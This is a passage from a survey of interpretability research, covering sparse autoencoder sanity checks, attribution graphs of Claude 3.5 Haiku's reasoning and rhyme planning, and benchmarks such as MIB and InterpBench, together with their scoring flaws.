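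The scoring method does detect some differences, since scores fell to about the level of guessing when Heap and colleagues replaced the input with fresh noise at every token. A random network still receives real text, and it gives similar activations each time the same word appears. A latent can therefore respond to one word and have an accurate description without the network having learned anything. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random copies often responded to only one or a few different tokens, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, a difference the average score doesn't show.

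Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They gave every latent a random direction and let training move it only a limited distance. The resulting autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
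| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The directions could move during training, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Within this limit, a direction of length 1 can have a learned component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the main model, which has 2,304 activations at each layer, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. So training could still move each latent a long way towards a real feature, and the encoder could still learn when each latent should fire.

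Korznikov and colleagues also tested directions that were completely fixed during training. Explained variation fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, so learning the directions does improve both scores. Detection with one latent hardly changed. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will track almost any concept by chance, so single-latent detection is a poor test of whether an autoencoder has found real features.

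Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variation, slightly more than the minimum Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right features. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the scores rather than autoencoders in general.

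### Finding what nobody was looking for

All the practical tests began with a known target, such as harmful intent, and gave the rival methods labelled examples or a description of it. Researchers who still use autoencoders mostly value them for exploration. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Their harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. The researchers doubted they would have spotted this with linear probes alone.

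Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws. One latent showed that the AI-written texts in a dataset were more likely than the human ones to end with a full stop. Another flagged ungrammatical sentences that a well-known language dataset had labelled as grammatical. They later found both flaws with logistic regression too, by looking at the texts where its predictions were most confident or contradicted the labels. But the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.

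Researchers can use the same procedure to generate hypotheses about how any two sets of texts differ, by listing the latents that differ most between the sets and reading their descriptions. The problem that Heap and colleagues found mostly doesn't affect this use, because the descriptions only have to be accurate about text, whether or not they reveal what the model has learned. The autoencoder can even come from a different model. When researchers explore a model's odd behaviour, the latents also have to affect its output. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, for example, researchers used latents to find and remove a bias in a classifier. Smith and colleagues considered such debugging one of the most promising uses, but it is harder to score than detection because nobody knows in advance what there is to find.

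Some newer designs address known faults, such as "feature absorption", in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for animals might not fire on dogs if another latent covers dogs. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce this problem by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Smith and colleagues called them an optimistic sign.

Better measures are also appearing. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (June 2026) matched latents in image models to properties that people had labelled, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They then edited photographs to change one property at a time and tested whether the matching latents switched on or off. Trained autoencoders passed this test, while untrained ones scored near zero. Larger dictionaries often did worse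 on it, even when they matched the labels better. Linear probes still matched the labelled properties much better than latents did. No one has yet shown that the measure works for language models.

People who had built autoencoders ran many of the negative tests. The DeepMind team had released Gemma Scope, the collection of autoencoders used in its own study, in AxBench and in most of Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments. Two members of the team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, co-wrote the Kantamneni paper, and Wu and colleagues, who wrote AxBench, thank Nanda for advice on choosing latents. Korznikov and colleagues had published their own autoencoder design in 2025. These researchers reported results that counted against the method, but they tested its usefulness only after the field had put great effort into it. Measures of reconstruction and sparsity gave quick, precise feedback on each new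 design, while a fair practical test required a task, labelled data and well-tuned baselines.

By late 2026, sparse autoencoders had become a tool for exploration, and researchers with a known target and labelled examples had good reason to try a linear probe first. The original argument for autoencoders had also weakened, because Cammarata's essay and Shone and Dunlap's retests suggested that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had believed.

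## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

A sparse autoencoder shows what a model represents at one point in its computation, but not how one representation leads to the next. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published two papers that tried to trace those steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described a method for drawing them as an "attribution graph". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic had released the previous October.

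### Building a graph

The method begins with a transcoder, which imitates a computation rather than rebuilding activations. It takes the input to a layer's neurons and predicts their output, using a few active units from a large dictionary. The two papers call these units features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads its input at one layer and can add to the neuron output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

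$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Here $a^k$ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer $k$, and $W^{k \to \ell}$ holds the directions they write at layer $\ell$. Training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features.

Replacing the model's neurons with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", whose errors build up from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each attention head draws on each earlier position, at the original model's values. These corrections guarantee that the output exactly matches Haiku's on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

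With these parts fixed, a feature $s$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to the input of a later feature $t$, where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight from $s$ to $t$. Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2, and a "say a capital" feature has strength 3 and a weight of 1, so it contributes 3. If the correction for errors contributes 1, the total input is 6, and a third of it comes from "Texas".

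Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. The researchers keep the features with the most influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes". Finally, they suppress or strengthen a supernode in the original model and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects.

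### Error nodes and frozen attention

The corrections for the transcoder's errors appear in the graph as error nodes. These feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so researchers cannot trace a cause back past them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

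A graph shows what information an attention head moved, but because attention is frozen, it also leaves out why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues tried the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph connected the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally" but did not show how induction heads had found it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the text of option B but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Anthropic researchers have since extended the graphs to cover part of what determines where heads attend.

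### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Haiku itself:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and Haiku names other state capitals |
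| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku gives answers that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers swapped in the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. This is the best evidence of the three because it produces the specific new answer the account predicts. It shows that Haiku represents the state separately and that changing this representation can change the capital Haiku names.

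Lindsey and colleagues go further and describe the process as genuine two-step reasoning. Their graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which they report as a shortcut working alongside the two steps. The swap does not show how much each route contributed to the original answer. As with edited facts, a strong enough intervention can override the model's normal behavior, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions often need unnaturally large values. Some swaps with places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention than the swap with California.

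### A rhyme for "grab it"

In the second example, Haiku is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of that line.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break before the second line of a couplet, Haiku ended that line with "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, which is the main evidence that the model writes towards a chosen word. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

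These results show that features at the line break can influence both the rhyme and the words before it. They are weaker evidence that Haiku usually plans its rhymes, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they could not tell whether the transcoder had missed the features or the model had not planned. Some of the injected endings also look forced. A poem about a bot named Claude continues "who tried to be helpful and green", and one of the successes listed for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare".

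### How closely the graphs match the model

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as success cases and a biased sample. The estimate does not measure how often the explanations they found satisfying were correct.

The graphs' correctness also depends partly on how closely the replacement model matches the original. The Haiku transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement model without corrections chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. That test left out the easiest cases, because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

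Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. But when they perturbed the corrected replacement model and the original model in the same way, the two diverged more with each layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects between nearby layers than for long chains of effects.

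Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is also automatic. If a graph connects feature A directly to feature B, suppressing A will almost always weaken B, because the experiment uses the same weights and frozen attention as the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say they get this result "for free", and that the real test is what happens further downstream. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

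In their addition example, a simple explanation fits the result of one intervention but not another. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such patterns.

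*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies a more general fault. In a small network whose mechanism the researchers knew, the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this, because one early feature that writes to many layers may incur a smaller penalty than a separate feature for each step. A graph with this fault might connect "Dallas" directly to "Austin" even if the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step. The fault can't easily explain the Haiku result, where the intermediate step did appear, but it means that a step's absence from a graph is weak evidence that the model skipped it.

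### Swapping all fifty states

Other researchers can now make these graphs for open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published replications and extensions in a joint post. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced the accompanying software and transcoders for small Llama and Gemma models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to a model that also handles images, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

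The closest thing to a test on related prompts is *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025). They grouped features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, by fixed rules instead of human judgement, and made a graph of the Dallas prompt for each of the 50 states. They then tried to change each state's answer to every other state's, a total of 2,450 swaps. The swaps worked 72.8% of the time with their groups, 4.2% with features chosen only for their influence in the graph, and 0.7% with random features. For swaps to Austin, where a human-labelled graph existed, the automatic groups worked for 40 of 49 states and the human ones for 38.

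The comparison with random features shows that the labels correspond to something real, and the method works on far more than one chosen prompt. However, each success is the best of seven combinations of city, state and capital features, and when the first attempt failed, the experiment searched for a strength that worked. The random features had the same advantages, so this does not explain the gap, but the 72.8% success rate overstates how often a single prediction fixed in advance would succeed. Results also varied by subject, with swaps between book authors succeeding 77.8% of the time and swaps between painters 18.9%.

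Birardi and Paulo made a new graph for every state, so they did not test whether the Dallas graph alone predicts what the model does with Oakland. They also did not try to predict which questions the unaltered model gets wrong.

### Rhymes in open models

No one outside Anthropic can repeat the rhyme experiment on Haiku, because its weights are not public. Researchers have instead looked for the same mechanism in open models, with mixed results.

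In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but its features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The researchers concluded that Gemma-2-2B improvises the rhyme, although it sometimes plans ahead when writing code.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with a simpler method. They added a direction for a different rhyme at the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in every model when they applied it to the last word, but it had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar split. They could use probes at the line break to predict the coming rhyme in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested.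 But when they replaced the line-break activations with those from another poem, only Gemma3 27B often switched to the other rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models kept relying on the rhyme word itself, so information that a probe detects at the line break may not affect the rhyme.

Studies also disagree about whether models prepare the rest of the line for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, then asked each model to complete what was left. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the line had been leading towards it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) pushed Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme and found that the resulting line made that rhyme no easier to produce than the original line did. They concluded that these models often choose a rhyme in advance but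 do little to prepare for it. Ameisen had helped develop the original method.

Together, these studies make the account of Haiku plausible, since at least one open model uses the line break in a similar way. They also show that not all language models use this mechanism to rhyme.

### How readers took the examples

Lindsey and colleagues put their main warnings near the start of a long paper, but they use a footnote to report that they found Claude planning its rhymes in "about half" the poems. A reader who commented on Anthropic's blog post about the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, wrote that "Claude decides on the word that the line should end with" and then works out the rest. The comment reads like a general description of the model, although the finding was about some poems.

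Other reactions varied. The AI newsletter The Sequence wrote that the papers provide "rigorous evidence" of multistep planning. Willison (2025) was more cautious in a note with the same title as the blog post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, writing that the results on different languages were "hinting at" a general mechanism. Among researchers, Nainani and colleagues credited the Anthropic team with "clear evidence" of planning in Haiku. Maar and colleagues described the same evidence as "a small number of persuasive examples" and designed their study to go beyond it.

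These are only individual reactions, since there seems to be no survey or systematic study of citations. They suggest that the stated limits helped specialists decide what to test next, but that people who repeated the examples did not always mention the limits. A memorable example is easy to repeat without the general warning. Readers would be more likely to remember that Haiku plans only some rhymes if the sentence about the rabbit included the figure for the other poems.

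## Benchmarks for interpretability methods

Lindsey and colleagues could not measure how often their graphs were right, because nobody knows exactly what Haiku computes. The same problem makes interpretability methods hard to rank. Some researchers avoid it by building networks whose mechanism they chose, then testing whether a method finds it. Others compare many methods by running them on the same ordinary models and using a common score.

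### Planting a known mechanism

In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The first instruction marks each letter 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, and Tracr turns this into neurons. The second averages the marks, and Tracr turns it into an attention head. Tracr gives each variable its own place in the activations, so a researcher knows where every step happens.

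Compiled networks look little like trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and no two variables overlap. For InterpBench, released in 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues therefore trained networks to implement known circuits. They chose each circuit, often from a Tracr program, and assigned its steps to particular components of a new network. During training they swapped the activations of those components between inputs, and penalised the network if its output didn't change as the circuit's would. They also penalised it if swapping any other component's activations changed the output.

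To test a discovery method, researchers have it score every connection in the network. They then calculate the chance that a randomly chosen connection inside the planted circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

A circuit can be awkward to write down even when researchers planted it in the network. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* converts InterpBench circuits into a format that treats every connection separately. For one network, copying only the 30 listed connections would have left out part of the computation. The version that preserved the computation had 587 connections.

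InterpBench's networks may also be too tidy, because their training discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the answer, whereas GPT-2 small has backup heads. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched each group of heads in the indirect object circuit separately. The backups had an effect of 0.74 and the main name movers only 0.14, because the backups compensated when the name movers were patched. When the researchers also held later components at their normal values, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. A method could do well on InterpBench without being tested on this kind of compensation, and it could still fail on mechanisms that nobody would think to write as a program.

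### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares methods on ordinary language models. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing two-digit arithmetic, and answering simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The variable track adds questions about cities. MIB includes a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly, which leaves 12 combinations of model and task in the circuit track. Part of the test data is private, and developers upload their circuits for scoring.

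In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's components or connections by importance. MIB keeps the top 0.1%, then the top 0.2%, and so on up to the whole model, replacing everything else with activations from a paired prompt that has a different answer. It calculates the faithfulness $F_j$ at each size $s_j$ and combines the results in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \sum_j (s_{j+1} - s_j)\,\frac{F_j + F_{j+1}}{2}, \qquad \text{CMD} = \sum_j (s_{j+1} - s_j)\,\frac{|1 - F_j| + |1 - F_{j+1}|}{2}$$

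CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Three hypothetical methods show the difference:

| Faithfulness of the method's circuits | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at every size | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0 up to half the model, then rising to 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 up to a fifth of the model, 5 at half, 1 for the whole | 2.25 | 1.95 |

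A random ranking achieves roughly the scores in the second row. The third method has the best CPR, although its circuits either do nothing or favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. A circuit can favour the right answer more strongly when it leaves out components that suppress that answer, such as GPT-2's negative name movers.

Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients did well in the first results, as did methods that learn which components to keep. EAP-IG, a common gradient method, averages the estimates at several points between the original prompt and its pair. It is much faster than patching connections one at a time. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no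 clear winner. An average of four existing methods did best on CPR, while filtering out connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts did best on CMD.

The averaging method scored 2.43 on CPR and 0.03 on CMD for indirect objects in GPT-2. A CPR of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43, so no single ranking can achieve both scores, and they must come from different circuits. The leaderboard doesn't show which circuit explains the model.

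MIB also includes one InterpBench network, where the methods rank differently. A simpler gradient method, which compares activations with their average, scored 0.78 there, while a version of EAP-IG scored 0.71. On indirect objects in GPT-2, the simpler method did worse, with a CMD of 0.29 compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. Part of that gap arises because MIB replaces activations with those from a paired prompt, as EAP-IG assumes, rather than with averages. Still, a method that does well on a planted circuit may not do well on an ordinary model.

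### A score of 5.6

By September 2026, a method called Matryoshka attribution led the leaderboard. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method scores each component and repeatedly picks a random number of components to keep. It keeps mostly the highest-scoring ones, replaces the rest, and adjusts the scores to increase the model's preference for the right answer.

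A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so an average of 5.6 is possible only if many circuits score higher than the model. Training encourages this because it maximises the logit difference, which has no upper limit, and samples all circuit sizes equally often, just as CPR weights them equally. The method is therefore trained on something very close to the benchmark's score.

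Vaidyanathan and colleagues rescored Arora and colleagues' published Matryoshka circuits in a version of the track that ranks whole components, and found that most of the method's lead in CPR came from overshoot. The sum of 1 − CMD over the 12 combinations was 1.0 for the Matryoshka circuits and 9.1 for circuits from their own method, where a perfect total is 12. However, Vaidyanathan and colleagues are promoting their own method, and they trained it only once on each combination. They also report that the Matryoshka circuits were still ahead on a measure that caps faithfulness at 1 and gives small circuits more weight.

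Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for rewarding overshoot and for giving small circuits too little weight. Circuits that contain at least half the model account for half the score, although circuits that large explain very little. They propose a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives equal weight to each doubling of circuit size. On this measure, their method sometimes scores slightly lower than an older gradient method.

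Faithfulness scores also don't show when a circuit is too general. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed each method's top-ranked attention heads and measured the damage to the intended task and to other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, a version of EAP-IG was among the best at finding heads whose removal disrupted the intended task. But the model uses those heads for many things, and on three of five tasks, removing them did more damage on average to the other tasks than to the intended one.

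### Neurons, latents and flexible maps

In MIB's other track, a method has to find a variable in a model's activations, such as the position of the right answer in the multiple-choice task. Suppose a model correctly answers B to one question and D to another. The test takes the features that supposedly hold the position and copies their values from the first question into the second. If the method has found the right features, the model should now answer B to the second question. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

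Arad and colleagues report these averages across the layers of Llama-3.1 8B:

| Variable | Trained directions | Individual activations | Autoencoder latents | All activations at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carrying the one in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Position of the right answer | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |

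MIB calls any individual activation in the model a neuron. A training procedure selected which neurons and which latents to swap. The neurons did better in all 12 available comparisons across Llama and Gemma. When researchers used only the best layer for each method, the latents were one point ahead in three of the comparisons. Like AxBench, this track tests only whether a method can find a known target.

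A competition entry that used a more flexible, non-linear map from activations to features raised the score for countries in Llama from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues warn that such a map may be powerful enough to find variables the model doesn't have. Denis Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 by using a sufficiently flexible map to get a perfect score on the indirect object task from language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A simpler non-linear map did about as well in the competition, so the gain may be real, but it still needs to be checked against a null baseline.

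SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, tests whole autoencoders rather than the search for one variable. It combines eight measures, including how well an autoencoder isolates concepts and helps researchers remove knowledge from a model. Karvonen and colleagues applied it to more than 200 autoencoders and found that designs with a better balance of reconstruction and sparsity, the usual proxy for quality, did not reliably do better on the practical measures. Matryoshka autoencoders did slightly worse on the proxy but much better at separating concepts, especially with large dictionaries.

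### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

CMD removes the reward for overshooting, but like CPR it depends on replacing everything outside the circuit. Suppose that a model prefers "Paris" to "Rome" by 4 points, of which neuron A supplies 3 and neuron B supplies 1. Both receive a signal from a head that carries the country. Neuron A adds 2 from this head to 1 from a component elsewhere, and outputs the total if it is positive. Neuron B needs only the head. One proposed circuit consists of the head and A, and another of the head and B. When a researcher replaces the rest of the network, the other input to A changes from 1 to −2:

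| Circuit | Contribution with A's other input intact | Contribution with it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neuron A | 3 | 0 |
| Head and neuron B | 1 | 1 |

The circuit with B gets the higher score, although A does three times as much in the working model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* calls this context distortion. One could reply that A's other input belongs in the circuit, so a circuit without it should score lower. The paper partly accepts this, suggesting that future methods should record which outside signals a circuit depends on.

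To find out how often scores go wrong, the researchers ran four discovery methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks. Ten tasks used InterpBench networks, and four used trained language models with circuits that people had already studied. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They then measured how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on another 100, usually by counting matching answers. For pairs of equal size from the same method, the score favoured the circuit with worse behaviour at these rates:

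| Replacement for the rest of the network | Trained language models | InterpBench |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average activations | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Choosing at random would be wrong about half the time. Error rates are higher in the trained models, though the tasks also differ. Changing the scoring formula doesn't solve the problem, because in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons on the trained models, three different scores were all higher for the worse circuit.

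Most errors in the first row were small. The chosen circuit did worse by an average of about one or two percentage points, depending on the discovery method. On a task with one answer per prompt, a point is only three answers out of 300, since the researchers ran each prompt with three different replacements. Errors with zeros were larger, averaging 11.75 points for one method. The researchers acknowledge that the measure of behaviour also replaces the rest of the network with activations from other prompts, so it can't show what either circuit does in an undisturbed model.

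The researchers also tested whether context distortion causes the errors. They took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. With up to 50 attempts per pair, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both sets for 96 pairs. For 60 pairs, they needed to restore only about 5% of the eligible components' inputs, typically those of a single component.

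MIB replaces activations with those from another prompt, which is the mildest of the three conditions. The paper did not test MIB's rankings. But on the indirect object identification task in GPT-2, the best competition entries had CMD scores of 0.02 or 0.03, and a difference that small is weak evidence of which circuit is better.

### Guarantees for an evaluation in progress

Researchers often check results during an evaluation and stop when the score looks good, or add more tests of the kind that failed. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for this. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July, offers intervals that do. The researcher first specifies which prompts and interventions the claim covers, and uses a score between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true average then stays within $b_n$ of the running average after every number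 of tests $n$:

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The formula spreads the probability of error over all the times at which the researcher might stop. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, it needs about 4,200 trials, while a test of fixed length needs 738. Asiaee reports that a version that accounts for how much the results vary cuts the number of trials by a factor of 10 to 30.

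The method also lets researchers concentrate on suspected failures. Suppose 1% of interventions are of a kind that always fails, and the rest succeed. A researcher who draws half the tests normally and the other half from that kind will see failures in 50.5% of tests. Giving each failure a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, brings the estimate back to 1%. When Asiaee applied the method to circuits for indirect objects in GPT-2 and to a small image network, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

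The guarantee covers sampling error in the chosen score. It doesn't cover every input, as a compact proof does, and a narrow interval doesn't correct a distorted faithfulness score. But requiring scores to lie between 0 and 1 would stop a circuit from getting extra credit for overshooting, as it can under CPR.

### Is a leaderboard gain just another artifact?

A critic could say that benchmarks give researchers a new way to publish without understanding anything. A team can optimize for a benchmark score, reach first place and publish the result, and MIB's circuit track never requires anyone to state what a component does. A method that scores well may also not work on other tasks. On the copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits from EAP-IG kept only 2–15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while circuits of the same size from ACDC, a slower method that tests connections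 by removing them, kept 79–99%.

However, benchmarks also make such failures easier to find. The error in the car circuit went uncorrected for six years, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues identified the overshoot in the leading MIB entry within about a month, because Arora and colleagues had released their circuits and the test was already set up. The variable track showed that autoencoder latents did worse than individual activations, which a few well-chosen examples could not have revealed.

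Arora and colleagues also found that their method ranked the same two attention heads in Llama-3.1 8B highly for subtraction, addition and calculations with months, in agreement with an earlier study. This finding about the model does not depend on their place on the leaderboard, and other researchers can test whether the heads do the same job in all three tasks.

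## Predicting behaviour on inputs not yet seen

Most benchmark scores compare a circuit with behaviour that researchers can already observe. Predicting what a model will do on new inputs is a stricter test, because the researcher has to settle on an explanation before seeing the result and can't adjust the labels or cut-offs afterwards. The prediction also has to beat a forecast based only on past outputs. If a model has named 98% of capitals correctly, that record is enough to predict that it will probably get the next one right, so a useful explanation would need to identify which capitals it will get wrong.

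New inputs can also separate explanations that fit the old ones equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses two accounts of how a translation model chooses a grammatical gender. The model may use a person's profession as a stand-in for gender or represent gender directly. Both accounts remain supported when researchers repeat the analysis, but they predict different translations of unfamiliar sentences. For example, a model that relies on the profession would probably choose the masculine form when translating "The mechanic finished her shift".

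### Two rules for brackets

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's activations on familiar inputs can predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to come after its matching opening bracket.

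| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training |
| `()))` | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | True | False | Final test only |

Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kinds, so its past outputs gave no useful clue to its rule. The models diverged on unfamiliar strings. Sixty-six accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18 accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket, a rule that would have failed in training. Li and colleagues suspect this rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

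The researchers predicted a model's rule by looking for attention heads that distinguish "violations", the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far. In `())(`, the third position is a violation. They called a head hierarchical if it made this distinction on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings, and predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule. The method missed about a third of the models that followed it.

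Li and colleagues also compared this method with two others on models held out from the fitting. The scores give the chance that a predictor ranks a random nesting model above a random model of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Predictor | Randomly chosen models | Models with an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
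| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On randomly chosen models, someone who knew only how the researchers had built and trained each model would have predicted its rule better than someone who had looked inside. The baseline's fall to 0.54 in the last column is largely automatic, because the models being ranked there share the same depth and weight decay (a training setting that pushes weights towards zero), and width made no significant difference. But that column does show that the heads carry information beyond those settings.

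The five statistics are general measures, such as how much attention goes to the last tenth of the string. A standard machine-learning method combined them without using the concept of nesting and predicted slightly better than the head that researchers could interpret, but it needed example models whose rule was already known. For the interpretable method, Li and colleagues instead had to know about the nesting rule to look for violations.

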